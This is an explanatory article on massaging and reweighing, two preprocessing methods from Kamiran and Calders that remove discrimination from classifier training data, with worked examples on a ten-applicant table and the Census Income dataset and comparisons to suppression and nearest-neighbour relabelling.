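# Massaging and Reweighing Training Data to Remove Discrimination: How the Methods Work and Where They Fail

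## Learning from records of discriminatory decisions

Massaging and reweighing are two ways of altering the data a classifier learns from so that it does not repeat past discrimination. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as job applicants to hire or reject, or loans to grant or refuse. Massaging changes some of the recorded outcomes before training, while reweighing leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes some records count more than others. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes both methods and is the source of the running example, the measure of discrimination and the assumptions used here.

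A learner is an algorithm that produces a classifier from past records. Each record contains facts about a person and a label, the outcome that person received. The learner searches for a rule whose outputs match the labels as often as possible, without distinguishing labels that reflect merit from those that reflect a recruiter's prejudice. If recruiters used to reject qualified women, a rule that does the same matches more of the labels, so the learner favors it. *Data analysis discrimination* (2015) points out that most data-mining methods assume that the historical data are correct and represent the population well. When either assumption fails, a model can discriminate even if its developers meant well.

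The problem predates the field. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a Dr Franglen wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that he studied how the admissions staff chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with theirs. A learning algorithm makes such adjustments automatically. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied one for that reason. According to the paper, the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system.

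### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods using an invented table of ten numbered job applicants, with a plus for those who got the job and a minus for those who did not.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | + |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | + |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | + |
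| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | − |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | + |

Sex is the sensitive attribute here, the characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Women are the deprived group, which gets the good outcome less often in the records, and men are the favoured group. The discrimination score is the favoured group's share of positive outcomes minus the deprived group's share:

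discrimination score = P(+ | favoured) − P(+ | deprived) = 4/5 − 2/5 = 40%

The same formula applies to a classifier's predictions, with predicted outcomes in place of recorded ones. The 40% is a gap in percentage points, and a woman in this table is half as likely as a man to get the job. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that a ratio or a measure from information theory would also have worked. They chose the difference because it is easy to interpret and because standard statistical tests for a gap between two groups start from it.

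The score doesn't show whether a gap could have arisen by chance. If someone dealt out the six jobs at random among these ten people, the men would get four or more of them about 26% of the time, so a real table this small would be weak evidence of discrimination. Kamiran and Calders assume plenty of data. They also handle only one sensitive attribute at a time, with two values, and the score depends on which attribute is used. When the attribute is ethnicity instead of sex, the same ten rows give a score of 58%, since five of the six natives got the job and only one of the four non-natives did.

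Naive Bayes, one of the learners in the experiments, works by counting. In the table, two of the six successful applicants and three of the four unsuccessful ones are women. Being a woman therefore multiplies the odds of a positive prediction by (2/6)/(3/4), about 0.44, while being a man multiplies them by (4/6)/(1/4), about 2.67. (Software usually smooths such counts a little.) If a man and a woman have the same ethnicity, degree and job type, the man's odds are six times the woman's.

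### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

The obvious remedy is to delete the sensitive attribute from the training data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) describes it as the "still dominant paradigm". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity off CVs in hiring.

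The rule "reject everyone who applied for a job in education and hire everyone else" can still be applied after the sex column is removed from the data on the ten applicants. It matches every label except applicant 5's. But everyone who applied for a job in education is a woman, so the rule hires all five men and two of the five women. Its discrimination score is 60%, higher than that of the labels.

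Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. The attributes that remain carry information about the missing one, and the learner picks it up from them. To show the effect on real data, they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, on four datasets, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it. These are the discrimination scores of the resulting trees:

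| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91% | 17.92% | −16.99 |
| Communities and Crimes | 40.14% | 38.07% | −2.07 |
| German Credit | 11.09% | 9.32% | −1.77 |
| Census Income | 16.48% | 16.65% | +0.17 |

The Census Income dataset contains 48,842 records of American adults, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Deleting sex raised the score very slightly. The remaining attributes largely explain this, since one of them records the person's family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among its values. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much the other attributes reveal about sex by training a model to predict it from them, and got an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group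 above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

On the Dutch census, where the task is to predict whether someone holds a prestigious occupation, deleting the sex attribute roughly halved the discrimination score, presumably because the other attributes are weaker substitutes for sex. A gap of almost 18 points still remained. Deletion can therefore help a good deal on one dataset and not at all on another, and its effect can't be known without checking.

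In a more controlled test, Ceccon and colleagues flipped a chosen share of the deprived group's positive training labels to negative, then tested the classifiers on unaltered data. The classifiers never had the sensitive attribute as an input. On Census Income, with no labels flipped, the classifier recognised high earners more often among men than among women, by 8 percentage points. The gap grew to 21 points when a fifth of the women's positive labels were flipped, and to 55 when all of them were. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, flipping labels produced no significant change in the gap. The other attributes in COMPAS are much poorer predictors of ethnicity (an AUC of 0.69), and a model that cannot distinguish the groups spreads the effect of the flipped labels across both.

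One could also delete the attributes that act as substitutes for the sensitive attribute. Kamiran and Calders use this method, which they call suppression, as their baseline. They remove the sensitive attribute, then the attribute most correlated with it, then the next. This reduces both discrimination and accuracy, because an attribute that reveals someone's group is often also relevant to the decision. Sharma (2026) observes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders face the same difficulty with postcodes, surnames and occupations.

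### Parity, error rates and kinds of bias

A model satisfies demographic parity when it gives the positive outcome to the same share of each group, whether or not its predictions are correct. The discrimination score of its predictions is then zero. A model has equal error rates, also called equalised odds, when its true positive rate (the share of truly positive cases it accepts) and its false positive rate (the share of truly negative cases it accepts) are each the same across groups. The gap in the flipping experiment is in true positive rates only.

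A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label. In the table it is 80% for men and 40% for women; in Census Income it is about 31% and 11%. When base rates differ, demographic parity and equal error rates are hard to satisfy together. A classifier that reproduced all ten labels in the table would have equal error rates, since it would make no errors in either group, but its discrimination score would be 40%.

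Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the correct ones, at random or in a pattern. Label bias is label noise whose rate depends on the group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an American health-care algorithm whose designers used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it. Less money had gone to Black patients than to others with the same needs, so the labels understated how ill Black patients were.

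Selection bias means that records are missing at rates that depend on group and label. Favier and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax-office model rated people without Dutch nationality as higher fraud risks. Its training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than their compatriots. Favier and colleagues think this is plausible but do not claim to have established it. If so, the training data contained too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch people.

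The discrimination score is 40% under either label bias or selection bias, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The employer may have turned down applicants 6, 7 and 9 although they were suitable, which would be label bias. Or all ten outcomes may have been right, but the records of other successful women were left out of the data, which would be selection bias.

A learner can also use ethnicity when the labels are correct and the file is complete. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if the borrower lost a job. The bank can hardly observe this, but if family support happens to correlate with ethnicity, a learner will use ethnicity to improve the bank's predictions. Kamiran and Calders hold that the bank may not use ethnicity this way, on ethical and legal grounds, despite the better predictions.

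### What counts as a solution

Kamiran and Calders define the task as using labelled records to learn a classifier with high accuracy and a low discrimination score on future cases. They make three assumptions that they call strong.

Kamiran and Calders aim for the most accurate classifier whose discrimination score is zero. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which may themselves be the product of discrimination, and they admit that the choice is debatable. They argue that any other measure would require a guess about which labels are wrong, and would then favour methods based on the same guess. For the bank, whose labels are correct, they regard accuracy as clearly the right aim.

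Favier and colleagues (Calders among them) later assumed instead that a biased process has distorted a fair world, and asked how accurate a model would be in that fair world. On this view, the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false, because researchers measure both on data they already believe to be biased. The objection seems right where the labels are biased, but fair labels to test against are available only in simulations and a few special datasets.

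Kamiran and Calders also assume that the classifier should not use the sensitive attribute when it makes a prediction. They argue that it would be contradictory to consult someone's sex to ensure that the decision does not depend on sex, and that a decision maker might have to answer in court for the resulting "reverse discrimination". This assumption rules out setting a lower pass mark for the deprived group. The attribute is still available during training, when both massaging and reweighing need it.

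Finally, the classifier's overall share of positive predictions should stay close to the share of positive labels in the records, because banks have limited money to lend and universities have limited places. In the table, this means six jobs. Zero discrimination then requires giving jobs to three men and three women, so at least one man who got a job must lose it and one woman who did not must gain one. Such a classifier can match at most 80% of the recorded labels.

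### From 2009 to 2012

Kamiran and Calders presented massaging, the earlier of the two methods, in *Classifying without discriminating* at a conference in Karachi in February 2009. Massaging aims to make the least intrusive changes that would leave the dataset unbiased, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. In the paper's tests on credit approval data, it cut discrimination significantly without losing much accuracy. Calders, Kamiran and their colleague Mykola Pechenizkiy introduced reweighing in a workshop paper later that year. Very few people worked on such questions then, and the field produced fewer than ten papers a year until 2016.

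The article that presented the two methods together appeared online in December 2011 and in print in 2012. The 2009 version of massaging used naive Bayes both to choose which labels to change and to learn from the changed data. The version in the article could use any combination of models for these two steps. The article also covered resampling, which duplicates and deletes records, for learning algorithms that cannot handle weights.

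Researchers usually sort methods against discrimination by when they act. Some methods clean the historical data and then run a standard learner. Others change the learner, for instance by choosing each question in a decision tree based on discrimination as well as accuracy. Others adjust a finished model. *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* (2013), an overview of the Eindhoven group's work, already used this division. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), Hort, Chen and colleagues sorted 341 publications this way and found 123 with methods that act before training, 212 during it and 56 after it, with some papers in more than one group.

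Massaging and reweighing both act before training and leave the learner unchanged, so an organisation can keep the software it has. Kamiran and Calders count this wide applicability as an advantage over methods tied to decision trees or naive Bayes. However, the methods control only the training data. They bring the discrimination score of those data to zero, and Kamiran and Calders consider it "likely" that a classifier trained on the data will also make less discriminatory predictions.

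## Massaging: choosing which labels to change

Massaging closes the gap between two groups' rates of positive labels in the training data. It changes some of the deprived group's negative labels to positive and the same number of the favoured group's positive labels to negative. A formula gives the number of labels to change in each group. To choose which ones, the method uses a ranker, a model that scores each record by its estimated chance of being positive.

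The algorithm of Kamiran and Calders has five steps:

1. Train a ranker on the original records and labels.
2. List the promotion candidates, who are the members of the deprived group with a negative label, with the highest score first.
3. List the demotion candidates, who are the members of the favoured group with a positive label, with the lowest score first.
4. Calculate M, the number of pairs to change, and flip the first M labels on each list.
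5. Train an ordinary classifier on the altered data.

Kamiran and Calders used two rankers: naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour model, which scores a record by the labels of the seven records most similar to it. A ranker has to produce graded scores. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would give every promotion candidate 0% and every demotion candidate 100%, so there would be no way to order the candidates within each list.

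For the ten job applicants, with sex as the sensitive attribute, naive Bayes produces these two lists:

| List | No. | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion (women, −) | 7 | Native | High school | Education | 40% |
| | 6 | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| | 9 | Non-native | University | Education | 2% |
| Demotion (men, +) | 4 | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | 69% |
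| | 2 | Native | University | Board | 89% |
| | 1 | Native | High school | Board | 98% |
| | 3 | Native | High school | Board | 98% |

M is 1 here, so applicant 7 gets a positive label and applicant 4 a negative one. Three of the five men and three of the five women now have positive labels, so the discrimination score is zero.

The ranker has learned to discriminate too. Applicant 10 is a woman with the same ethnicity, degree and job type as applicants 1 and 3, but she scores 93% and they score 98%. This has little effect on which labels change, because each list contains only one sex and naive Bayes multiplies every woman's odds by the same factor, which leaves the order of the women unchanged. (With a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour model, sex can affect the order.) In this example, sex accounts for the whole difference in score between applicants 7 and 4, the two people whose labels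 change. Adding one to each count, a common form of smoothing, reproduces the published scores to within about a percentage point. With those counts, a man with applicant 7's ethnicity, degree and job type would score 69%, the same as applicant 4.

Other patterns in the labels do affect the order. Applicant 7, a native with a high school diploma, ranks ahead of two non-native women with university degrees. Only one of the four applicants with a university degree got a job, so the ranker lowers the women's scores for having degrees as well as for being non-native. On the other list, the man at the top is the only non-native who got a job. After the exchange, all six natives have a positive label and all four non-natives have a negative one. The discrimination score for sex has fallen from 40% to zero, while the score for ethnicity has risen from 58% to 100%.

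A larger dataset would rarely give such an extreme result, but the same cause applies to datasets of any size. The ranker learns from the same records as any other model, so the cases it ranks as borderline reflect any other prejudices in those records. Kamiran and Calders, who handle one sensitive attribute at a time, note that black women may be deprived while white women are favoured, even though women as a whole are worse off than men.

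### How many labels to change

Let D be the number of people in the deprived group, F the number in the favoured group, and N the total. One promotion raises the deprived group's share of positive labels by 1/D. One demotion lowers the favoured group's share by 1/F. Each pair of flips therefore lowers the discrimination score by

1/D + 1/F = N / (D × F)

and the number of pairs that brings the score to zero is

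M = discrimination score × D × F / N

For the ten applicants this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.

M is also the number of extra positive labels the deprived group would need to match the positive rate of the whole population, which is one for the women in the table. After massaging, both groups have this overall rate.

M is often not a whole number, and Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slightly negative discrimination score. On small datasets the score can fall well below zero. If the sensitive attribute in the table is ethnicity, M is 0.583 × 4 × 6 / 10 = 1.4, which rounds up to 2. Three of the six natives and three of the four non-natives then have positive labels, so a 58-point gap in favour of the natives becomes a 25-point gap against them. The teaching text *Pre-processing Algorithms* reaches the same result with another ten-row table. Rounding down to 1 would have left a 17-point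 gap in the original direction, which is closer to zero. With thousands of records, rounding has little effect.

The Census Income data come from the 1994 US census, according to UCI's *Census Income* (1996). They cover 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the discrimination score of the labels is 19.45%. This gives

M = 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842 ≈ 2,105.3

or 2,106 pairs after rounding up. Massaging therefore changes 4,212 labels, 8.6% of the total. The *uci census codebook* gives the overall share of positive labels as 23.93%, and the counts for each sex follow from that:

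| Group | Records | Positive labels before | Change | Positive labels after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16,192 | 1,769 | +2,106 | 3,875 | 23.9% |
| Men | 32,650 | 9,918 | −2,106 | 7,812 | 23.9% |

The changes to 8.6% of the labels fall unevenly. The number of women with a positive label more than doubles, and 54% of the women labelled as high earners in the new data were low earners in the census. About a fifth of the men with positive labels lose them. In hiring data, one can read a changed label as the decision a fair employer would have made, but the census labels record incomes. If a woman earned $30,000 in 1994, a changed label misstates her income and can at most stand for what she might have earned in a fairer labour market.

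Flipping the labels of the highest-scoring negatives can also make data less fair. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) uses this operation to add bias to datasets on purpose, to test other methods. Its algorithm trains a classifier, ranks one group's negative records by score and turns a chosen fraction of them positive, starting from the top. Massaging corrects a gap only because it promotes members of the group with the lower rate of positive labels and stops after M pairs.

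### Why pairs of flips are the cheapest correction

Kamiran and Calders justify the paired flips with a theorem about the trade-off between accuracy and discrimination. Their Theorem 1 starts from a perfect classifier, whose predictions match every label, and asks how much accuracy it must give up to reach a lower discrimination score. If the overall share of positive predictions has to stay the same, the answer for the best possible classifier is

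loss of accuracy = 2 × (D/N) × (F/N) × reduction in the discrimination score

The proof works by counting errors. Suppose that women are the deprived group. Rejecting women with positive labels or accepting men with negative ones adds errors and widens the gap, so the best classifier does neither. It can only accept women with negative labels and reject men with positive ones. Each of these changes adds one error, and there must be equally many of both to keep the number of positives constant. No other set of changes reaches the same score with fewer errors. The same argument applies to labels instead of predictions, so massaging makes the fewest flips that bring the score to zero while keeping the share of positives constant. This gives a precise meaning to the "least intrusive modifications" that *Classifying without discriminating* had aimed for.

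The trade-off is linear, so each point of reduction in discrimination lowers accuracy by the same amount. On Census Income, a perfect classifier loses 0.44 points of accuracy for each point removed, and 8.6 points for removing the whole gap. Massaging also changes 8.6% of the labels, because the calculation is the same. For a given gap, the loss is largest when the two groups are the same size. If the deprived group made up 5% of the records, each point would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points, since a few promotions would be enough to change the share of that group with positive labels.

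If the share of positives may change, the theorem has a second version:

loss of accuracy = (size of the smaller group / N) × reduction in the discrimination score

The best strategy is then to change only members of the smaller group, because each person makes up a larger share of it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports the same tendency on real data, where selecting for fairness among models of nearly equal accuracy tends to change the predictions of people in the smaller group. On Census Income, changing only the smaller group would promote 3,150 women and demote nobody. This takes about a quarter fewer changes than massaging and lowers accuracy by 6.4 points instead of 8.6.

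It would also raise the share of high earners in the data from 24% to 30%, so a bank with a fixed amount to lend could not use it. Comparing classifiers with different acceptance rates can also be misleading, because even naive baselines change in both accuracy and discrimination when they accept more or fewer people (Žliobaitė, 2015, *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*).

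The effect of a flip also depends on how discrimination is measured. When the score is a difference and the groups are equally large, promoting a woman and demoting a man reduce it by the same amount. Some later methods use a ratio instead. *GFLC* (2025), which describes a graph-based method for correcting labels, calculates how a flip would change the lower group's positive rate divided by the higher group's, where 1 means parity. In the table of applicants, this ratio starts at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Promoting one woman raises it to 0.75, while demoting one man raises it only to 0.67. A method that chose the flip that improved the ratio most would start with a promotion, and would need a separate rule to keep the number of jobs at six.

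### Choosing by score instead of at random

Theorem 1 gives the number of labels to change but doesn't specify which ones. The table has three promotion candidates and four demotion candidates, which make twelve possible pairs. Changing both labels in any pair brings the discrimination score to zero, but some pairs reduce accuracy on future cases more than others.

Theorem 2 in the paper covers an imperfect classifier with accuracy a that changes some of its predictions at random within each combination of group and predicted outcome. A change creates an error if the original prediction was right, which has probability a, and corrects one otherwise. Each change therefore adds 2a − 1 errors on average, so the total loss is the loss in Theorem 1 multiplied by 2a − 1, and the trade-off remains linear.

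The decision tree that Kamiran and Calders trained on Census Income had an accuracy of 86.05% and a discrimination score of 16.48%. By the formula, reducing that score to zero with random pairs of changes would lower accuracy by about 5.3 points. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 76% of the time, so the random changes would remove about half of the tree's advantage over it. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes a function in the EthicML library that flips randomly chosen predictions to reach demographic parity.

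Scores allow a better choice. Suppose a person's score η is the true probability that someone with their characteristics has a positive label. Rejecting everyone with these characteristics produces errors at the rate η, and accepting them produces errors at the rate 1 − η. Switching from rejection to acceptance therefore raises the error rate by 1 − 2η. At a score of 49%, the switch adds an average of 0.02 errors per person, and at 2% it adds 0.96. The term 1 − 2η also appears in the error formula in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026).

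If the scores in the table were true probabilities, promoting applicant 7 would add 0.20 expected errors, and promoting applicant 6 or 9 would add 0.96. Demoting applicant 4 would add 0.38, applicant 2 would add 0.78, and applicant 1 or 3 would add 0.96. Massaging promotes applicant 7 and demotes applicant 4, which would add 0.58 expected errors in total, compared with an average of 1.48 for a random pair.

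Accuracy then no longer falls linearly. The first changes affect people whose scores are close to 50%, so they reduce accuracy only a little. Later changes reduce it more because they affect people for whom the ranker's predictions are more certain. Kamiran and Calders tested this case on Census Income with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and naive Bayes, but did not analyse it mathematically. For all three models, changing predictions by score kept considerably more accuracy than changing them at random.

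Sharma and colleagues give the exact form of the best classifier under demographic parity when the share of positives is free to change. The most accurate rule without a fairness condition accepts everyone whose score is at least 1/2. Demographic parity raises this cut-off for the favoured group and lowers it for the deprived group, each by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. On Census Income, the women's cut-off would move about twice as far as the men's.

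Kamiran and Calders treat separate cut-offs as an upper limit that their own methods can approach but not beat, and do not allow such cut-offs in the final classifier. Massaging uses the same idea at an earlier stage. It changes the labels of people who would fall between the old and new cut-offs, and the final classifier then learns from the changed labels. The theorems apply when someone changes predictions directly. They do not give the accuracy of the final classifier, because a model trained on changed labels may reproduce the changes only in part.

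### Highest score is not the same as nearest to the boundary

The massaging algorithm sorts records by score and doesn't use their distance from the decision boundary. Kamiran and Calders nevertheless explain their choice of records by saying that those "closest to the decision border" change first. Hort and colleagues repeat this explanation, as does *Pre-processing Algorithms*. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* describes the Relabeller, a function in the themis-ml library, in similar terms.

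The two orders are the same when the ranker's predictions match the recorded labels. In the table of applicants, everyone with a negative label scores below 50% and everyone with a positive label scores above it, so the highest-scoring woman with a negative label is also the one nearest to the boundary. On real data, the predictions and labels often differ. On Census Income, for instance, the decision tree's predictions did not match about 14% of the labels in testing.

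Suppose four women have negative labels and scores of 90%, 55%, 48% and 20%. Massaging promotes them in that order. Sorting them by distance from a boundary at 50% would instead give 48%, 55%, 20% and 90%. If M were 1, the algorithm would change the label of the woman at 90%, but a programmer who followed the usual description would change the label of the woman at 48%.

If the scores are reliable, the algorithm is right here and the description is wrong. Promoting the woman at 48% adds 0.04 expected errors, while promoting the woman at 90% reduces them by 0.8 (1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8). Her record resembles those of people who nearly always get a positive outcome, so she is also the more plausible victim of discrimination. However, her label may be wrong for an unrelated reason, or the ranker may lack a fact that would explain it, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

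A flip of this kind may also have little effect on the model's decisions, even though it contributes to M and lowers the discrimination score of the training data as much as any other promotion. A model similar to the ranker would already accept people like the woman at 90%, whatever her own label was. The same is true of demotions, which begin with the lowest-scoring men who have positive labels.

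### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) also change labels before training, but they start from individuals instead of group totals. They base their method on situation testing, which has a basis in law and compares how an employer or landlord treats people who are alike except for the protected characteristic. For each person, they find the most similar records inside and outside the protected group. If the two sets of neighbours received significantly different treatment, Luong et al. mark the person as discriminated against and change the recorded decision.

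Kamiran and Calders consider this very close to massaging, especially when massaging uses a nearest-neighbour ranker. The main difference is that massaging changes only as many labels as it needs to remove the gap between the groups. According to Kamiran and Calders, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini continue until all the labels are consistent.

The job applicants show how far apart the results can be. Take the simplest version, with one nearest neighbour of each sex, and measure similarity by the number of matching entries for ethnicity, degree and job type. For applicant 7, the nearest man is applicant 1 or 3 and the nearest woman is applicant 10, and all of them got jobs. For applicants 6 and 9, the nearest man is applicant 5, who did not get a job, and the nearest woman is the other of the two, who did not get one either. None of the three women has neighbours whose treatment differs by sex,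 so none of their labels changes and the 40% gap remains. No man applied for a job in education, so the records contain no close male comparison for these women. (Local massaging, a later variant, deals with gaps that another attribute such as job type may explain.)

Massaging has the opposite weakness, because it can treat identical people differently. Applicants 6 and 9 have the same entry in every column. When ethnicity is the sensitive attribute, M rounds up to 2 and the promotion list starts with applicant 5, followed by 6 and 9 with equal scores. The order of the rows alone decides which of these two women gets a positive label and which keeps her negative one.

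Massaging thus guarantees that the discrimination score of the labels is zero, or just below it after rounding, and that the number of positive labels stays the same. It does not guarantee that similar people are treated consistently. Nearest-neighbour relabelling aims for that consistency, using a chosen measure of similarity and a chosen threshold for a significant difference, but it does not guarantee a particular discrimination score or number of positive labels. Kamiran and Calders think its output is probably preferable legally, since fewer "illegal inconsistencies" remain in the data, but they consider it unclear whether a classifier trained on that output would be free of discrimination.

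Consistency is also much harder to achieve with few changes. In *iFlipper*, Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2022) looked for the fewest flips that would keep disagreements between similar people below a set limit. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so in practice exact solutions take too long on large datasets, and they developed an approximation instead. Flipping one label at a time can fail even with four people. Suppose they stand in a row, each similar only to those next to them, with labels +, +, − and −. The two in the middle disagree. Changing either one's label removes that disagreement but creates another with the neighbour on the other side, so a method that accepts only immediate improvements stops without a solution. Flipping the first two labels together would solve the problem. Massaging avoids this difficulty because the discrimination score depends only on each group's totals,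 and each flip affects those totals independently of the others.

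## Reweighing and resampling: changing how much each record counts

Reweighing closes the gap between two groups' rates of positive labels without changing any label. It gives each record a weight, which sets how much the record counts in training. In the table of job applicants, hired women and rejected men are rarer than they would be if sex and outcome were unrelated, so their records get weights above one. Rejected women and hired men are more common than they would be, so their records get weights below one.

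### The weight formula

Let P(s) be the share of records that belong to group s, P(c) the share that have label c, and P(s,c) the share that have both. If group and label were independent, the share with both would be P(s) × P(c). Kamiran and Calders divide this expected share by the observed one:

W(s,c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s,c)

Half of the applicants are women, 60% of all applicants got a job, and 20% are women who got a job. A hired woman's weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5. The other weights follow in the same way:

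| Combination | Applicants | Records | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, + | 8, 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, − | 6, 7, 9 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, + | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, − | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five units of weight in each group are now positive, so the discrimination score is zero. The same holds for any dataset in which all four combinations occur. With N records in total, a combination contains N × P(s,c) records, and multiplying by the weight gives a total of N × P(s) × P(c). Adding up both labels gives the group N × P(s), which is its original size. The positive share of the group's weight is therefore

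N × P(s) × P(+) / (N × P(s)) = P(+)

After reweighing, the weighted positive rate in every group equals the overall positive rate. The total weight of the positive labels also equals their original number, so the share of positives stays the same, as it does under massaging. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, massaging overshot to a 25-point gap against the natives, while reweighing, which needs no rounding, gives a gap of exactly zero.

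Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(s) shows that the weight is the overall rate of a label divided by the rate of that label within the group. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) says higher weights go to "underrepresented groups" with desirable outcomes and overrepresented groups with undesirable ones. That is a little misleading, since the table has as many women as men and the weights still range from 0.67 to 2.

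On Census Income, the weights are 2.19 for high-earning women, 0.85 for low-earning women, 0.79 for high-earning men and 1.09 for low-earning men. The 1,769 high-earning women therefore count as about 3,874. Massaging reaches almost the same number by relabelling 2,106 low-earning women as high earners, whereas reweighing doesn't change anyone's recorded income.

This correction suits selection bias better than label bias. If records of other successful women are missing from the file, extra weight on applicants 8 and 10 can make up for their absence, as long as the missing women resemble those two. But if applicants 6, 7 and 9 should have got jobs, their wrong labels stay in the data and only count for a third less.

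### How weights enter training

Many learners work by minimising a loss, which adds up a penalty for each record according to how far the prediction is from the label. Weights multiply the penalties:

total loss = Σ wᵢ × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the prediction for record i, yᵢ is its label, wᵢ is its weight and ℓ is the penalty. Learners that count records, such as naive Bayes, add up weights instead. Without weights, being a woman multiplied the odds of a positive prediction by 0.44. With weights, women account for three of the six units of weight among successful applicants and two of the four among unsuccessful ones, so the factor becomes (3/6)/(2/4) = 1. The factor for men is also 1. Sex no longer directly affects the prediction, although attributes related to sex can still affect it.

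Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as a case of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors count more than others. A spam filter, for example, does more harm by hiding a real message than by letting an advertisement through. In reweighing, an error counts as much as the record's weight, which depends on both group and label. The weights come from frequencies in the data, so nobody has to estimate the harm that each error does.

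Two simple rules for the job applicants show the effect of weighting. The earlier rule, which rejects only those who applied for a job in education, makes one error, on applicant 5. The rule "hire the natives and reject the non-natives" makes two, on applicants 4 and 7. A learner that minimises the number of errors chooses the first rule, even though its score for sex is 60%. With weights, the first rule has a total error of 2 and the second has 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42, so the learner chooses the second. That rule hires three men and three women, so its score for sex is zero, but its score for ethnicity is 100%.

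The weights can also make the data more unequal by ethnicity. In the weighted table, records with positive labels carry 89% of the natives' weight and 18% of the non-natives'. The gap has grown from 58 points to 70, compared with 100 after massaging.

For a learner that can use the sensitive attribute, reweighing has the same effect as separate cut-offs for the two groups. Suppose someone in group s has probability η of a positive label. Rejecting that person has an expected cost of η × W(s,+), and accepting them has an expected cost of (1 − η) × W(s,−). Accepting is cheaper when

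η > W(s,−) / (W(s,+) + W(s,−))

Without weights, the cut-off is 50%. With the weights in the table, it is 31% for women and 73% for men.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, express the same result as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a positive label. In logistic regression, a model that predicts log-odds as a weighted sum of the attributes, reweighing moves each group's predictions by

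log-odds of the overall positive rate − log-odds of the group's positive rate

For the job applicants, the shift is +0.81 for women and −0.98 for men. The smaller group generally shifts more, because the larger group has more influence on the overall rate. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the group with the higher rate shifted by −0.26 when it made up a fifth of the data and by −0.07 when it made up four fifths. The formula holds for large samples and a correctly specified model that includes group membership and has no penalty on its coefficients. Kamiran and Calders withhold the sensitive attribute from the final classifier, so it can reproduce these shifts only to the extent that other attributes reveal group membership.

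### The cost in variance

A large weight makes a record count for more but adds no information. Applicant 5 is the only rejected man, and giving him a weight of 2 does not show what a second rejected man would look like. Adding another rejected man to the file would lower the weight to 1.36, and with no rejected men the formula would divide by zero.

The effective sample size measures how much precision the weights cost. The average of n independent values, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. With weights, the variance of the average is σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². The weighted data are therefore as precise as an unweighted sample of size

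effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the job applicants, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 12.08, so the effective sample size is 100 / 12.08, or about 8.3. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample by about 1.7 applicants. On Census Income, the effective sample size is about 45,600 out of 48,842, a reduction of under 7%.

The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the values being averaged, which is only roughly true here because the weights depend on the labels. It can also hide a serious problem in one small combination. Applicant 5 provides all the weight of the rejected men and half the weight of all rejections. He has a university degree, as do two of the three rejected women. In the unweighted table, a degree multiplies the odds of a positive prediction in naive Bayes by (1/6)/(3/4), or 0.22. Weighting lowers this factor to (0.75/6)/(3.33/4), or 0.15.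 Correcting for sex has increased the penalty for a degree, mainly because the only rejected man happens to have one.

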